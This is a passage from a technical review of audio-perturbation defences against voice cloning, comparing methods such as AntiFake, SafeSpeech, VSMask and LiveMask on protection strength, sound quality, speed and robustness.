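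A stricter test required that the clone be blocked and that the protected recording have good predicted sound quality and intelligible words. A clone counted as blocked if it had the wrong voice, sounded bad or garbled the words. VoiceGuard passed for 80% of recordings and Attack-VC for 33–48%. Without the psychoacoustic model, VoiceGuard still passed for 76%, so most of its improvement over Attack-VC came from perturbing the waveform.

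Masking mainly improved the sound, raising the predicted quality of the protected recordings from 3.71 to 4.07 out of 5. The size of this gain is uncertain because the full method scored only 3.65 in the main comparison, which used the same conversion model.

### Covering several encoders at once

Attack-VC and VoiceGuard each optimise against one cloning model, but a protector rarely knows which model the attacker will use. AntiFake therefore optimises one perturbation against four speaker encoders by summing their losses. Yu and colleagues chose encoders with different designs, from a recurrent network to a transformer, and with embeddings ranging from 128 to 1,024 numbers. They reasoned that good encoders must all pick up similar features of a voice, so a perturbation that changes those features for four encoders is likely to affect a fifth.

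Many encoders, including SV2TTS's, average the embeddings of a clip's segments, so the average can move far from the original even when some segments have hardly moved. AntiFake therefore gives each segment a weight that shrinks as its embedding moves away from the original, which focuses the optimisation on the segments that have moved least.

In the targeted version, the user helps choose the target voice. AntiFake picks five recordings at random, each by a different speaker, and ranks them by how far their embeddings lie from the user's. The user then rates from 1 to 5 how different each voice sounds from their own. AntiFake combines the ranking and the ratings because two voices can have embeddings that are far apart and still sound alike to a person.

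The target speaker only sets the direction of the change. None of the resulting clones sounded like the user, but only 13.6% sounded like the target. When the target was of the other gender, 82.4% of the clones took on that gender. Yu and colleagues suggest that encoders are more consistent with one another on gender than on individual identity. A man's family can also more easily recognise a clone of him as fake if it sounds like a woman.

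AntiFake keeps the perturbation quiet by adjusting it to the ear's sensitivity at different frequencies and accounting for its loudness relative to the speech. This approximates masking without calculating a full threshold. Yu and colleagues found that at least 98.5% of the clones that had passed a verifier before protection no longer passed afterward. Protecting a recording took an average of 197 seconds on a high-end graphics card.

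The table gives their results as they added encoders to the optimisation. The last three columns contain the share of previously accepted clones that verifiers rejected after protection, for two open text-to-speech models and the commercial service ElevenLabs.

| Encoders used | Predicted quality of protected recording (1–5) | YourTTS | Tortoise | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 3.84 | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
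| AdaIN, GE2E | 3.62 | 3.6% | 36.8% | 88.6% |
| AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP | 3.46 | 100% | 24.6% | 90.6% |
| AdaIN, GE2E, H/ASP, ViT | 3.37 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |

Each added encoder lowered the quality of the recording, because the perturbation had to change more features. Protection against YourTTS jumped from almost nothing to 100% when H/ASP, YourTTS's own encoder, was added to the set. The results on open models are therefore only weak evidence about models whose encoders are unknown. ElevenLabs is a better test, because Yu and colleagues did not know its encoder.

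### A hard limit at the masking threshold

AntiFake and VoiceGuard treat audibility as a penalty, which the optimisation weighs against protection. The recording sounds bad if the penalty's weight is too low, and the voice remains easy to clone if it is too high. Silence-the-Mimic replaces the penalty with fixed limits. It computes the masking threshold once, before the optimisation starts, and uses it to set the permitted range for every frequency at every moment. After each step, it brings any value outside this range back within it. This is the projection step of projected gradient descent, with limits that vary with the speech instead of one ε for the whole recording.

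At its strictest setting, the method changes only the inaudible parts of the speech, those below the masking threshold. Xu's experiments used a looser setting that also allowed changes of up to 0.15, on a logarithmic scale, to the audible parts. The perturbations Xu tested were therefore not fully masked, even under the method's own model of hearing.

A fixed limit also saves time. Silence-the-Mimic needs 80 rounds, which took 1–4 seconds per recording, depending on the cloning model. AntiFake's usual 1,000 rounds took 38–58 seconds on the same hardware, and VoiceGuard took 31–156. Most of the time saved comes from needing fewer rounds, since AntiFake was only about 1.6 times slower when Xu also stopped it after 80. But AntiFake uses its later rounds largely to repair the sound, which weakens the protection. On the text-to-speech model GPT-SoVITS, going from 80 to 1,000 rounds raised the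 predicted quality from 2.80 to 3.25 but lowered the share of clones that the verifier ECAPA-TDNN rejected from 91% to 73%.

Keeping the perturbation near the masking threshold was not enough for good sound. Xu also penalised abrupt changes in the perturbation over time when protecting against two of the four models. Without this penalty, the predicted quality for those two fell from 3.6–3.8 to 2.7–2.8, even with the limits at each frequency still in force. A perturbation can thus stay within its limits at every moment and still produce audible artefacts if it changes too quickly.

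Whether the perturbation had a target also mattered. When Xu switched to an untargeted perturbation, quality fell for three of the four models, including by 0.58 points on GPT-SoVITS. Yu and colleagues had found a difference in the other direction, with predicted quality of 3.44 for their untargeted version and 3.32 for the targeted one, but that gap is small compared with the variation between recordings. A target may help more when the limits on the perturbation are strict, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

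### How much sound quality protection costs

Xu's tests on the voice conversion model FreeVC show the trade-off most clearly. Xu ran AntiFake for 500 rounds with several strengths of its penalty on audible change. The last column gives PESQ, a standard measure that compares a processed recording with the original and has a maximum of about 4.5.

| Method | Clones rejected by ECAPA-TDNN | Predicted quality (1–5) | PESQ |
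|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, original penalty | 95.0% | 1.57 | 1.22 |
| AntiFake, penalty × 2 | 77.6% | 3.22 | 1.95 |
| AntiFake, penalty × 4 | 55.2% | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| AntiFake, penalty × 10 | 3.3% | 3.80 | 2.99 |
| VoiceGuard | 84.4% | 2.99 | 1.79 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 98.8% | 3.80 | 2.86 |

AntiFake protected the recordings only when it lowered their quality. At the quality that Silence-the-Mimic achieved, AntiFake stopped almost no clones. The comparison may favor Silence-the-Mimic, the newer method, because Xu adapted AntiFake by swapping in each cloning model's own encoder and chose the penalty by hand. AntiFake was designed to work against several encoders rather than to perform as well as possible against one.

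When Xu instead tested transfer to ElevenLabs, with perturbations optimised against three other models, AntiFake protected better. Verifiers rejected 82% of the clones made from its recordings and 72% of those made from Silence-the-Mimic's. But AntiFake's recordings had a lower predicted quality, 2.30 compared with 3.37. Yu and colleagues had measured 3.37 for AntiFake with the same quality-prediction network, using different speech and a different set of encoders. How much AntiFake damages a recording therefore depends heavily on the settings and on who runs the test.

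Later methods have reduced the damage that Wenger and colleagues found, but they have not eliminated it. The speaker remained recognisable in VoiceGuard's protected recordings in 97–100% of cases. In Yu and colleagues' usability test, 24 people transcribed AntiFake's protected speech correctly and rated its quality at 3.54 out of 5 on average. That is good enough for a voice message, but perhaps not for a singer's or podcaster's recordings. Silence-the-Mimic's PESQ scores of 2.4–2.9 are well below the maximum, so its changes are probably audible, at least in a quiet room. The exact loss of quality is hard to judge because Xu used no human listeners and did not report the predicted quality of the original recordings.

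Some cloning models are harder to mislead. On TriAAN-VC, whose encoder produces embeddings of varying length, Silence-the-Mimic, VoiceGuard and AntiFake at its usual settings each blocked only about two-thirds of clones. Changing AntiFake's penalty weights raised ECAPA-TDNN's rejection rate to 91% with a predicted quality of 2.60, and to nearly 100% with a predicted quality of 1.49. Fan and colleagues could not get Attack-VC or VoiceGuard to work on SeedVC, even with full access to the model. Like CosyVoice 2, SeedVC also takes spectral features directly from the reference clip.

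## Can recordings be made useless for training a clone?

AntiFake and similar methods mislead a model that takes a single clip as input. An attacker who has several minutes of someone's speech can instead fine-tune a model on it, which usually gives a closer copy. Some models, such as VITS, can only learn a new voice this way. Fine-tuning no longer takes much skill. In *SafeSpeech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model through the web interface of GPT-SoVITS, which splits and transcribes the recordings and runs the training.

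During fine-tuning, the model generates speech from the transcript of each recording, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that speech and the recording. Models of this kind often take a speaker number instead of a clip and learn a vector for that number during training, so a perturbation aimed at a speaker encoder may have no encoder to disrupt. Because the voice is still audible in the protected recording, the model can learn it. Researchers have tried to prevent this with *unlearnable speech*, recordings altered so that a model trained on them does not acquire the speaker's voice.

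### Leaving the model little to learn

The idea comes from image classification. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, added small perturbations to training images so that a classifier made almost no errors on them from early in its training. If f is a surrogate classifier with weights θ, x an image, y its correct label and L the training loss, they solve

minimise over θ [ minimise over δ  L(f(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

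In practice, they train the surrogate for a few steps, use projected gradient descent to find the perturbation that lowers its loss, and repeat until the surrogate's error rate is very low. An ordinary adversarial example does the opposite. The model is already trained, so θ stays fixed and the perturbation raises the loss:

maximise over δ  L(f(x + δ), y)

A low loss hinders the attacker because a model learns from its errors. With a squared-error loss, for example, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a perturbation that cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the change to the weights roughly 50 times smaller. If all images of one class share a perturbation, the model can also learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object. It then fails on new images that lack the perturbation.

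On CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, a classifier trained on normal images recognised 95% of new images, while one trained on protected images recognised only 16–20%. Perturbations that raised the loss worked less well. They did not stop the classifier from learning when they were computed separately for each image, and when images shared a single perturbation, an attacker could partly get round it by ending the training early.

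In a test on faces, Huang, Ma and colleagues protected the photos of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The trained system recognised those 50 in only 16% of new photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photos showed the same protected person, because it had learned from the other people's photos how faces differ. Zero-shot cloning models can likewise imitate people who were never in their training data, so unlearnable speech is mainly a defence against fine-tuning.

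### POP and the reconstruction loss

A speech model usually minimises several losses at once, and a perturbation can't influence all of them. VITS has five, one of which concerns how long each sound lasts and does not depend on the waveform. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection*, therefore based their method, Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP), on the reconstruction loss alone:

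L = ‖ mel(x) − mel(x̂) ‖₁

Here x is the recording, x̂ is the model's reconstruction of it, and mel is a spectrogram with frequency bands spaced to roughly match how people hear pitch. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the two spectrograms.

Speech models with very different designs all learn to make their output resemble the recording, so a perturbation that lowers the loss for this goal on one surrogate may lower it for other models too. VITS's other audio losses are less useful here, since models such as GlowTTS lack some of them. POP also leaves out the outer minimisation. It keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and optimises only the perturbation, which avoids repeatedly training a large model. To limit audibility, it changes no sample by more than 8/255, or about 0.031.

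Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on audiobook recordings of 50 speakers. POP raised the word error rate from 22% to 127% for MB-iSTFT-VITS (a faster variant of VITS), from 27% to 106% for VITS, and from 32% to 110% for GlowTTS. The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser may insert words missing from the text. Listeners' ratings of the quality of MB-iSTFT-VITS's output fell from 4.50 to 0.18 out of 5. Perturbations computed on MB-iSTFT-VITS also raised the word error rate of the other two models, to 124% for VITS and 76–81% for GlowTTS.

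However, the results for the two VITS models depended on the favourable assumption that the models would train on exactly the part of each recording that POP had perturbed. POP perturbed only a fixed part to save time, but VITS normally trains on randomly chosen segments. In a smaller test with 16 minutes of one person's speech, training on random segments cut the word error rate from 110% to 63%. Perturbing the whole recording raised it to 90%, but took 7 seconds per recording instead of 2.

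A year later, the same group retested POP on six fine-tuned models in *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The original version barely changed speaker similarity. On GPT-SoVITS, for example, similarity was 0.671 with POP and 0.685 without. The whole-recording version reduced similarity to 0.30 or less on all six models, but the protected recordings sounded much worse, with a PESQ score of 1.67 compared with 3.32.

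### SafeSpeech and SPEC

SafeSpeech keeps the reconstruction loss and adds a term that pulls the surrogate's output towards random noise. Zhang and colleagues added it because careful listeners could still make out some speech in clones when they used the reconstruction loss alone. They call the combination Speech PErturbative Concealment (SPEC):

L_SPEC = L_mel + β · L_noise

L_noise = KL(x̂, z) + ‖ x̂ − z ‖₁

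L_mel is the reconstruction loss, now measured against the protected recording. In L_noise, x̂ and z are the mel spectrograms of the surrogate's output and of random noise, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The researchers set β to 10. They hope that an attacker's model will also learn to produce noise.

SafeSpeech limits its perturbation to 8/255, as POP does. It also penalises changes to the spectrogram and any drop in a standard estimate of speech intelligibility.

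The main test used about eight minutes of one woman's speech for fine-tuning. SafeSpeech used BERT-VITS2 as its surrogate model and did not use the other four. Each cell gives the word error rate, then the similarity to the real speaker. The researchers count a similarity above 0.25 as a successful clone.

| Fine-tuned model | No protection | Attack-VC | AntiFake | SafeSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
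| BERT-VITS2 | 24%, 0.604 | 31%, 0.525 | 49%, 0.254 | 100%, 0.204 |
| StyleTTS2 | 24%, 0.587 | 20%, 0.419 | 43%, 0.214 | 58%, −0.011 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21%, 0.668 | 27%, 0.527 | 58%, 0.234 | 95%, 0.172 |
| VITS | 20%, 0.652 | 30%, 0.638 | 64%, 0.221 | 93%, 0.178 |
| GlowTTS | 31%, 0.466 | 63%, 0.289 | 98%, 0.090 | 102%, 0.081 |

Attack-VC gave little protection, as expected of a perturbation aimed at an encoder. But AntiFake lowered the clone's similarity to the speaker almost as much as SafeSpeech did on four of the five models, even though Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods cannot withstand fine-tuning. This may be because AntiFake changes the recording itself more, so the model learns an altered voice. Its protected recordings had a similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for SafeSpeech and 0.97 for Attack-VC. SafeSpeech's clearer advantage is that it makes the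 clone's words hard to understand.

That advantage was smaller in a second test with 18 speakers. StyleTTS2's word error rate rose only from 7% to 17%, so its output was still mostly intelligible, and its similarity of 0.267 was just above the threshold. The choice of surrogate mattered less, since BERT-VITS2 still had a word error rate of 94% and a similarity of 0.215 with MB-iSTFT-VITS as the surrogate.

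Zhang and colleagues also tried SafeSpeech on five zero-shot models that they had not used to compute the perturbation. Similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 on F5-TTS, but still reached 0.301 on FishSpeech, the model most resistant to the protection. They credit the noise term, which conceals information about the speaker in the clip. The E2E-VGuard experiments covered seven zero-shot models, five of which Zhang and colleagues had not tried before. Similarity averaged about 0.25 with SafeSpeech, 0.22 with AntiFake and 0.60 without protection. SafeSpeech, which was built to disrupt training, thus did about as well as AntiFake, which was built to mislead encoders. This suggests that the size of the perturbation may matter as much as the loss used to compute it. Jin and colleagues later included both POP and SafeSpeech in their benchmark of newer models.

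The perturbation is audible. In a survey, 80 listeners rated the naturalness of SafeSpeech's protected recordings at 3.19 out of 5, although nearly all of them correctly judged whether the speaker was the same as in the original. Estimates of its loudness differ widely. The speech carried about 60 times as much energy as the perturbation at the chosen setting in the SafeSpeech experiments, but only about 6 times as much in the E2E-VGuard experiments.

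### Misleading the transcript as well

Recordings from social media rarely come with transcripts, so an attacker will usually transcribe them with a speech recogniser. E2E-VGuard's perturbation makes the recogniser produce readable but wrong text, so the cloning model learns to match the wrong sounds to the words. The perturbation also moves the speaker's features away from the original in several encoders, much as AntiFake does, and a psychoacoustic model limits how much of the change listeners can hear. E2E-VGuard therefore relies on adversarial examples instead of error-minimising perturbations, though it defends against the same attacker.

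On the six fine-tuned models, the untargeted version of E2E-VGuard reduced similarity to 0.08–0.16, with word error rates of 22–96%. SafeSpeech left similarity at 0.18–0.46 on the same models. It did worst on CosyVoice, where the clone was both recognisable (similarity 0.459) and easy to understand (word error rate 9%). When Zhang and colleagues sent recordings protected by E2E-VGuard to commercial cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, average similarity fell from 0.689 to 0.203.

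An attacker can get around incorrect automatic transcripts by typing out the words, since people can still understand the protected recordings. With the correct text, GPT-SoVITS still had a word error rate of 40–74%, compared with 66–95% with automatic transcripts, and similarity was 0.16–0.28. Much of the protection therefore comes from the altered audio itself. Listeners rated the protected recordings at 3.52 out of 5, compared with 4.79 for the originals, so this protection also audibly reduces quality.

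### Mixing in clean recordings

In one SafeSpeech experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-VITS2 on five speakers and protected only one, who accounted for 108 of the 738 recordings. The clone of that speaker's voice had a word error rate of 108% and a similarity of 0.221, compared with averages of 17% and 0.686 for the other four. The model learned the other voices despite the protected recordings, but their clean recordings did not help it learn the protected voice.

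The researchers then continued training the model on clean recordings of five new speakers. The word error rate for the protected speaker fell to 37%, but similarity dropped further, to 0.126. The model's speech had become clearer again while its output drifted towards the new voices.

Clean recordings of the *same* person are a much harder case, which the POP, SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard experiments do not cover. SafeSpeech's threat model assumes that the attacker can't get the unprotected originals. But most people who start protecting their recordings will already have unprotected ones online.

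Image experiments suggest that protecting only some of a person's recordings would not stop a model from learning from the rest. When Huang, Ma and colleagues protected 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a classifier trained on the full mixture still recognised 87% of new images. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84%, so the protected images added little. If speech behaves in the same way, a few minutes of old, clean recordings would be enough to fine-tune a model, however many protected ones the person has published since. An attacker who can tell the two apart could also leave out the protected ones.

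### Longer training and better-prepared models

The speech experiments trained each model for a fixed time, so they don't show whether an attacker who trained for longer would eventually learn the voice. In the image experiments, error-minimising perturbations worked throughout training.

Stopping training early may be the greater risk. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) tested whether an outsider can tell which speakers and recordings a fine-tuned speech model was trained on. It reports scores of 0.900 for speakers and 0.748 for individual recordings when training stopped early, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models thus pick up a voice before they memorise the details of particular recordings. If the same is true of protected recordings, a partly trained model might imitate the speaker better than the finished one.

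The two sets of StyleTTS2 results are consistent with this. With SafeSpeech's protection, similarity was 0.366 after 50 passes through the recordings in the E2E-VGuard experiments, but −0.011 after 100 passes in the SafeSpeech experiments. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how the researchers obtained the transcripts, so the length of training may not be the cause of the difference in similarity.

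A model's earlier training also affects how well perturbations work. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearnable images lose much of their effect on a classifier that has already learned from other images. In one test on CIFAR-10, such a classifier reached 62% accuracy with error-minimising perturbations and 84% without them. On the harder CIFAR-100, the perturbations made almost no difference: accuracy was 55.5% with them and 55.7% without. The classifier already had useful features for recognising objects, so it could rely less on the perturbations. Li, Xu and colleagues restored the protection by tying perturbations to wrong class labels, but researchers would have to adapt this method for speech.

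Voice fine-tuning always starts from a trained model, so the speech results already include some of this effect. But the versions of VITS, MB-iSTFT-VITS and GlowTTS in the SafeSpeech tests had been pretrained on only 24 hours of speech by one reader. CosyVoice can imitate new speakers even before fine-tuning, and SafeSpeech did worst on it in the later tests. However, SafeSpeech lowered similarity to below 0.29 on two versions of Llasa, another zero-shot model, so the pattern is not consistent.

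Attackers can also switch to adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately difficult versions of its data. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that this breaks error-minimising protection on images. SafeSpeech resisted this training better. When the attacker's perturbations were as large as the protector's, the word error rate fell from 100% to 83% and similarity stayed below 0.2. With a protective perturbation half the usual size, similarity rose as high as 0.315.

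A model that fails to imitate a speaker may still be close to succeeding. In *SoK*, a review of 187 works on unlearnable data and machine unlearning, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in image and text experiments that small changes to a model's weights can recover knowledge it seemed to lack. They call this "shallow" unlearnability. To test for it in speech, researchers could fine-tune a model on protected recordings, then briefly on a few clean ones of the same person. If it learned to imitate the voice much sooner than a model that had never heard the speaker, the protected recordings would have taught it something.

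## Can speech be protected while it is being spoken?

The protections described so far need a finished recording. Phone calls and live streams don't provide one in time, because listeners can hear and record each word a moment after it is spoken. Researchers have mainly tried either using a network to predict a suitable perturbation for upcoming speech, or computing one pattern in advance and applying it to everything the speaker says.

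### Why the usual optimisation comes too late

Researchers measure a method's speed by its *real-time coefficient*, the processing time divided by the length of the audio. If the coefficient is above 1, the software falls further behind the longer the person talks. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a coefficient of about 20 for Attack-VC with 1,500 rounds of optimisation. For AntiFake, *SpeechShield* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured about 4–7 with 150–165 rounds, while *Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports 28. *SpeechShield* also measured 3–6 for SafeSpeech, on a data-centre graphics card that few callers own.

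Faster optimisation helps, and Xu reports that Silence-the-Mimic is up to 45.3 times as fast as earlier methods. But these methods optimise over the complete recording, so even a coefficient below 1 is not enough for a conversation. If someone speaks for ten seconds and the coefficient is 0.2, processing starts after ten seconds and takes two more, so the other person hears the first word twelve seconds late. Shorter windows reduce the delay, but each one needs its own optimisation.

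If speech is sent on immediately and the perturbation is added when it is ready, the sound has changed by then and the perturbation no longer fits it, as Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) point out in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*. They trained a network to forecast the perturbation that would work best a moment later, and used it to stop a speech recogniser from transcribing conversations. Measured by word error rate, it disrupted the recogniser 3.9 times as much as the methods they compared it with.

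### How VSMask predicts a perturbation

VSMask was the first system to apply this idea to voice cloning. The speaker supplies some clean recordings, and a network trains on them for less than five minutes on a high-end graphics card. The goal is the same as Attack-VC's, except that moving away from the real speaker counts as much as moving towards another one. The training adjusts the network's weights instead of the perturbation.

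Once trained, the network needs a single pass for each new perturbation. During a call, VSMask repeats four steps:

1. Take the latest 1.25 seconds of speech and convert them to a spectrogram.
2. Run the network once to get a perturbation 0.4 seconds long.
3. Convert the perturbation to sound and add it to the speech, starting 0.4 seconds after the end of the window.
4. Move the window forward by 0.4 seconds.

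The speech from 0 to 1.25 seconds therefore determines the perturbation for 1.65 to 2.05 seconds, and the speech from 0.4 to 1.65 seconds determines the one for 2.05 to 2.45. The network takes about 13 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, and the conversions take about 200, so each perturbation is ready in roughly half of the 400 milliseconds available. VSMask adds no delay to the call because it never holds the speech back.

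This leaves the first 1.65 seconds exposed, and an attacker could extract that part and clone the voice from it. VSMask covers it with a *universal perturbation*, which works whatever the person says. Wang and colleagues split the speaker's recordings into 1.65-second clips and used projected gradient descent to find a single perturbation that misleads the encoder on all of them. They called this perturbation a header and added it to the training recordings before training the network, so that the two would work together.

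A masking threshold depends on the speech that masks the perturbation, which has not yet been spoken, so VSMask uses fixed limits based on the sensitivity of human hearing. Between 1.6 and 4 kHz, where the ear is most sensitive, the limit is 15% below the normal ε. It is 15% above ε at lower frequencies and equal to ε at higher ones.

### How well prediction protects

Wang and colleagues tested VSMask on 60 speakers with the voice conversion model AdaIN-VC. Without protection, 86–93% of the clones passed a verifier. With VSMask, none did, the same result as slow optimisation over the whole recording. Repeating the universal header throughout the speech let 9–13% of the clones pass, even with a slightly larger perturbation. In more than three-quarters of their answers, 25 listeners judged that the clones definitely had a different voice.

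VSMask also makes the speaker harder to recognise. The verifier accepted 99% of the original recordings but only 69% of the protected ones, so someone who runs VSMask while calling a bank might fail the bank's voice check. Over 90% of the listeners' answers rated the noise as acceptable or better.

These results depend on knowing the attacker's model. When Wang and colleagues trained VSMask for one of three models and cloned with another, up to 15% of the clones passed. In *ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team tested VSMask on three models it had not been trained for, and 14–34% of the clones passed. They attribute this to VSMask's reliance on a single cloning model.

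### One pattern for everything a speaker says

Enkidu does no prediction at all. It computes one pattern for each speaker and adds it to the spectrogram repeatedly, like tiles along a wall. If S(f, m) is the spectrogram's value at frequency f and time step m, the protected value is

S′(f, m) = S(f, m) + 0.4 · δ(f, m mod 120)

The pattern δ repeats every 120 time steps. Feng and colleagues optimised it on 70 short clips of the speaker, about six minutes in total, so that a speaker-verification encoder would no longer match the protected clips to the originals. They did not use a cloning model. During optimisation, they shifted the speech at random and left some segments unperturbed so that the pattern would not depend on lining up with particular sounds.

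Applying the pattern requires only an addition and conversion to and from a spectrogram. Feng and colleagues report that this takes at most 4 milliseconds per second of audio and needs 4 megabytes of memory. They measured the speed on both the processor and the graphics card of a server, but did not test a phone. Because they timed complete recordings, their results show that the method can keep up with speech, but not how much delay a caller would notice.

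Enkidu's protection is much weaker than VSMask's was against VSMask's own target model. On average, five verifiers rejected 64–76% of the clones, depending on the cloning model. In a separate test without protection, the same verifiers rejected 28–32%. The protected results come from only about 30 clips of one speaker, so small differences mean little. Strengthening the pattern did not reliably raise the rejection rate. With one cloning model and the verifier ECAPA-TDNN, the rate was 69% at the default strength of 0.4, 34% at 0.6 and 62% at 0.7.

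In a test on Chinese speech, verifiers rejected 99–100% of the clones. They also rejected 99–100% when the speech was protected with AntiFake or with V-Cloak, a voice-disguising tool that had stopped few clones in English. There is no figure for unprotected Chinese speech, so it isn't clear how many of the rejections were due to the protection. Jin and colleagues have since included Enkidu in their benchmark of newer models.

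*FreeTalk* (2025) also learns a reusable pattern for each speaker. In *CloneShield*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) aim for a perturbation that works across speakers as well as sentences.

### Filtering instead of adding noise

The live version of ClearMask, called LiveMask, changes the speech without adding a separate noise. It first removes 16 fixed frequencies, chosen to change the speaker's spectrogram as much as possible. It then adds a short artificial reverberation, as if the person were in a slightly different room. With *h* as the list of numbers that defines the reverberation, each output sample is a weighted sum of recent input samples:

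x′[n] = h[0] · x[n] + h[1] · x[n − 1] + … + h[1439] · x[n − 1439]

At 48,000 samples per second, these 1,440 numbers span 30 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues chose that length because people hear reflections that arrive after that as an echo. They optimised *h* on 150 seconds of the user's speech, against several speaker encoders at once.

The calculation needs about 70 million operations per second of audio, a small fraction of the 3 billion per second that the paper quotes for a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. The paper's delay figure of about 30 milliseconds is the length of the reverberation, not a measurement from a call.

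ECAPA-TDNN rejected at least 99.7% of the clones made by three models that LiveMask had not been optimised for, compared with 4–11% without protection. It also rejected 98.8% of the clones from ElevenLabs and 97.4% from Play.ht, both commercial services. Both steps were necessary, because on the open models removing the frequencies alone stopped 63–79% of the clones and the reverberation alone stopped 84–94%.

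This is the best published result for live protection, but none of the studies discussed here independently repeated it. It also doesn't show that reusing a pattern works better than predicting one, since LiveMask was optimised against several encoders and VSMask against only one. Sound quality is also hard to compare. On a standard intelligibility estimate that runs from 0 to 1, the two live methods LiveMask and Enkidu scored 0.59 and 0.71. That difference is smaller than the one between AntiFake's scores in two studies, which were 0.34 in the ClearMask tests and 0.83 in the Enkidu tests.

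Filtering live speech to hide the speaker's identity is an older idea. *SceneGuard* (2025) describes VoiceBlock, a 2022 system that keeps adjusting a filter as the person talks. VoiceBlock was designed to evade speaker recognition rather than prevent voice cloning.

### Starting from a pattern and refining it

In SpeechShield, Liu and colleagues compute a starting perturbation for each speaker, then refine it with a few rounds of optimisation for each new window of speech. They also optimise a compressed representation of the audio, which has far fewer values than the waveform. On clips averaging 3.4 seconds, SpeechShield needed 7 rounds and 1.9 seconds to reach a set level of protection, while SafeSpeech needed 110 rounds and 21.9 seconds.

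Since the software must record a window before it can refine the perturbation, the total delay for such a clip would be over five seconds, which may be acceptable for a live stream but not for a conversation. With a 0.9-second window and 5 rounds of refinement, processing took 0.65 seconds, so the delay would still be about 1.5 seconds. The optimisation also uses a text-to-speech model that needs a transcript, so a live system would have to transcribe each window first.

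SpeechShield mainly targets attackers who fine-tune a model. Models trained on its protected speech produced largely unintelligible output, with a word error rate of 75% even after the 5 quick rounds. Its standard version barely affected the zero-shot model Seed-VC, whose clones still had a similarity of 0.79 to the speaker. Adding a speaker-embedding term to the optimisation reduced the similarity to 0.19. The noise is also loud, with nearly twice as much energy as the speech in tests with real microphones and loudspeakers.

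Some papers describe their systems as real-time but give less evidence for it. *VoiceShield* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) alters the spectrum and rhythm of speech, and reports that 46 of 50 English pairs and all 50 Korean pairs fell below the verifier's threshold. That threshold was 0.5, twice the 0.25 used for the same type of verifier in the VSMask and ClearMask tests, which makes rejection much easier. The paper gives no latency figure, and one of the system's networks processes the audio backwards as well as forwards, so it has to wait for later speech.

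| Method | Processing per second of audio | Added delay | Device | Clones rejected (without protection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSMask | About 0.5 s | None | Ordinary processor | 100% on the model it was trained for (7–14%); 66–86% on others (4–11%) |
| Enkidu | At most 0.004 s | Not measured | Server | 64–76% (28–32%) |
| LiveMask | 70 million operations | About 0.03 s, by calculation | Raspberry Pi 4, by calculation | 99.7–100% (4–11%) |
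| SpeechShield | 0.4–0.6 s | Length of the window plus processing | Data-centre graphics card | Not reported; tested mainly against fine-tuning |

### What speed costs

An attacker can estimate a reused pattern more accurately each time the person speaks. Averaging many clips tends to cancel out the speech, which varies, but not the pattern, which stays constant. The attacker may not need many clips, because an added pattern is audible by itself whenever the speaker pauses. Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason not to build VSMask on a repeating perturbation. FreeTalk perturbs randomly chosen parts of the recording, partly to make its pattern harder to estimate. Feng and colleagues tested Enkidu against general-purpose noise removal and similar processing, but not against an attacker who estimates the pattern.

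LiveMask adds nothing during silence, so an attacker learns less from pauses. It still uses the same filter in every call, so an attacker with enough recordings could in principle estimate it. Attempts to undo the reverberation failed in the ClearMask tests, but those tests used the offline version, which computes a new reverberation for each recording.

VSMask constantly changes its perturbation, but its network has to generate each one before the speech it covers is spoken. The last part of each perturbation falls 0.8 seconds after the latest audio the network has received, long enough for the speaker to say several syllables, start laughing or stop. Each perturbation therefore has to work for many possible continuations. VSMask's main tests used people reading sentences aloud, which is steadier than conversation, so its protection may be weaker on a real call.

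Perturbations that a network generates in one pass may also be easier to remove. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that a denoiser built with knowledge of such a network could largely remove the network's perturbations, while perturbations optimised separately for each recording were harder to remove. The study covered only perturbations against speaker recognition, and nobody has run the same comparison on VSMask.

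### Someone recording in the same room

Software that alters a digital audio stream cannot protect a speaker from a nearby phone that records the unprocessed voice. Xu's threat model for Silence-the-Mimic explicitly excludes attackers who can record the victim directly, and Enkidu and LiveMask do not protect against them either.

VSMask is a partial exception, because it can play its perturbation aloud. It has to predict the perturbation that upcoming speech will need, since software can delay a digital stream but not a voice in a room. Wang and colleagues placed a laptop running VSMask 50 centimetres from a person reading aloud at about 75 decibels, and an iPhone one metre away as the eavesdropper. Once the perturbation reached 50 decibels, none of the clones made from the iPhone's recording passed the verifier, while most still passed when the laptop played white noise at the same volume.

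This test took place in one quiet room and used a correction for that room's acoustics, which would have to be recomputed elsewhere. An eavesdropper with several microphones might be able to separate the laptop's sound from the voice. To stay protected, the speaker would have to keep a noise source running beside them whenever someone might be recording.

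## Does the protection survive compression, re-recording and noise removal?

A protected clip usually changes before anyone clones it. A video platform compresses it, a phone line cuts off its high frequencies, someone plays it aloud and records it again, or an editing app removes the background noise. These are ordinary uses of audio, but each one alters the samples that the protector computed.

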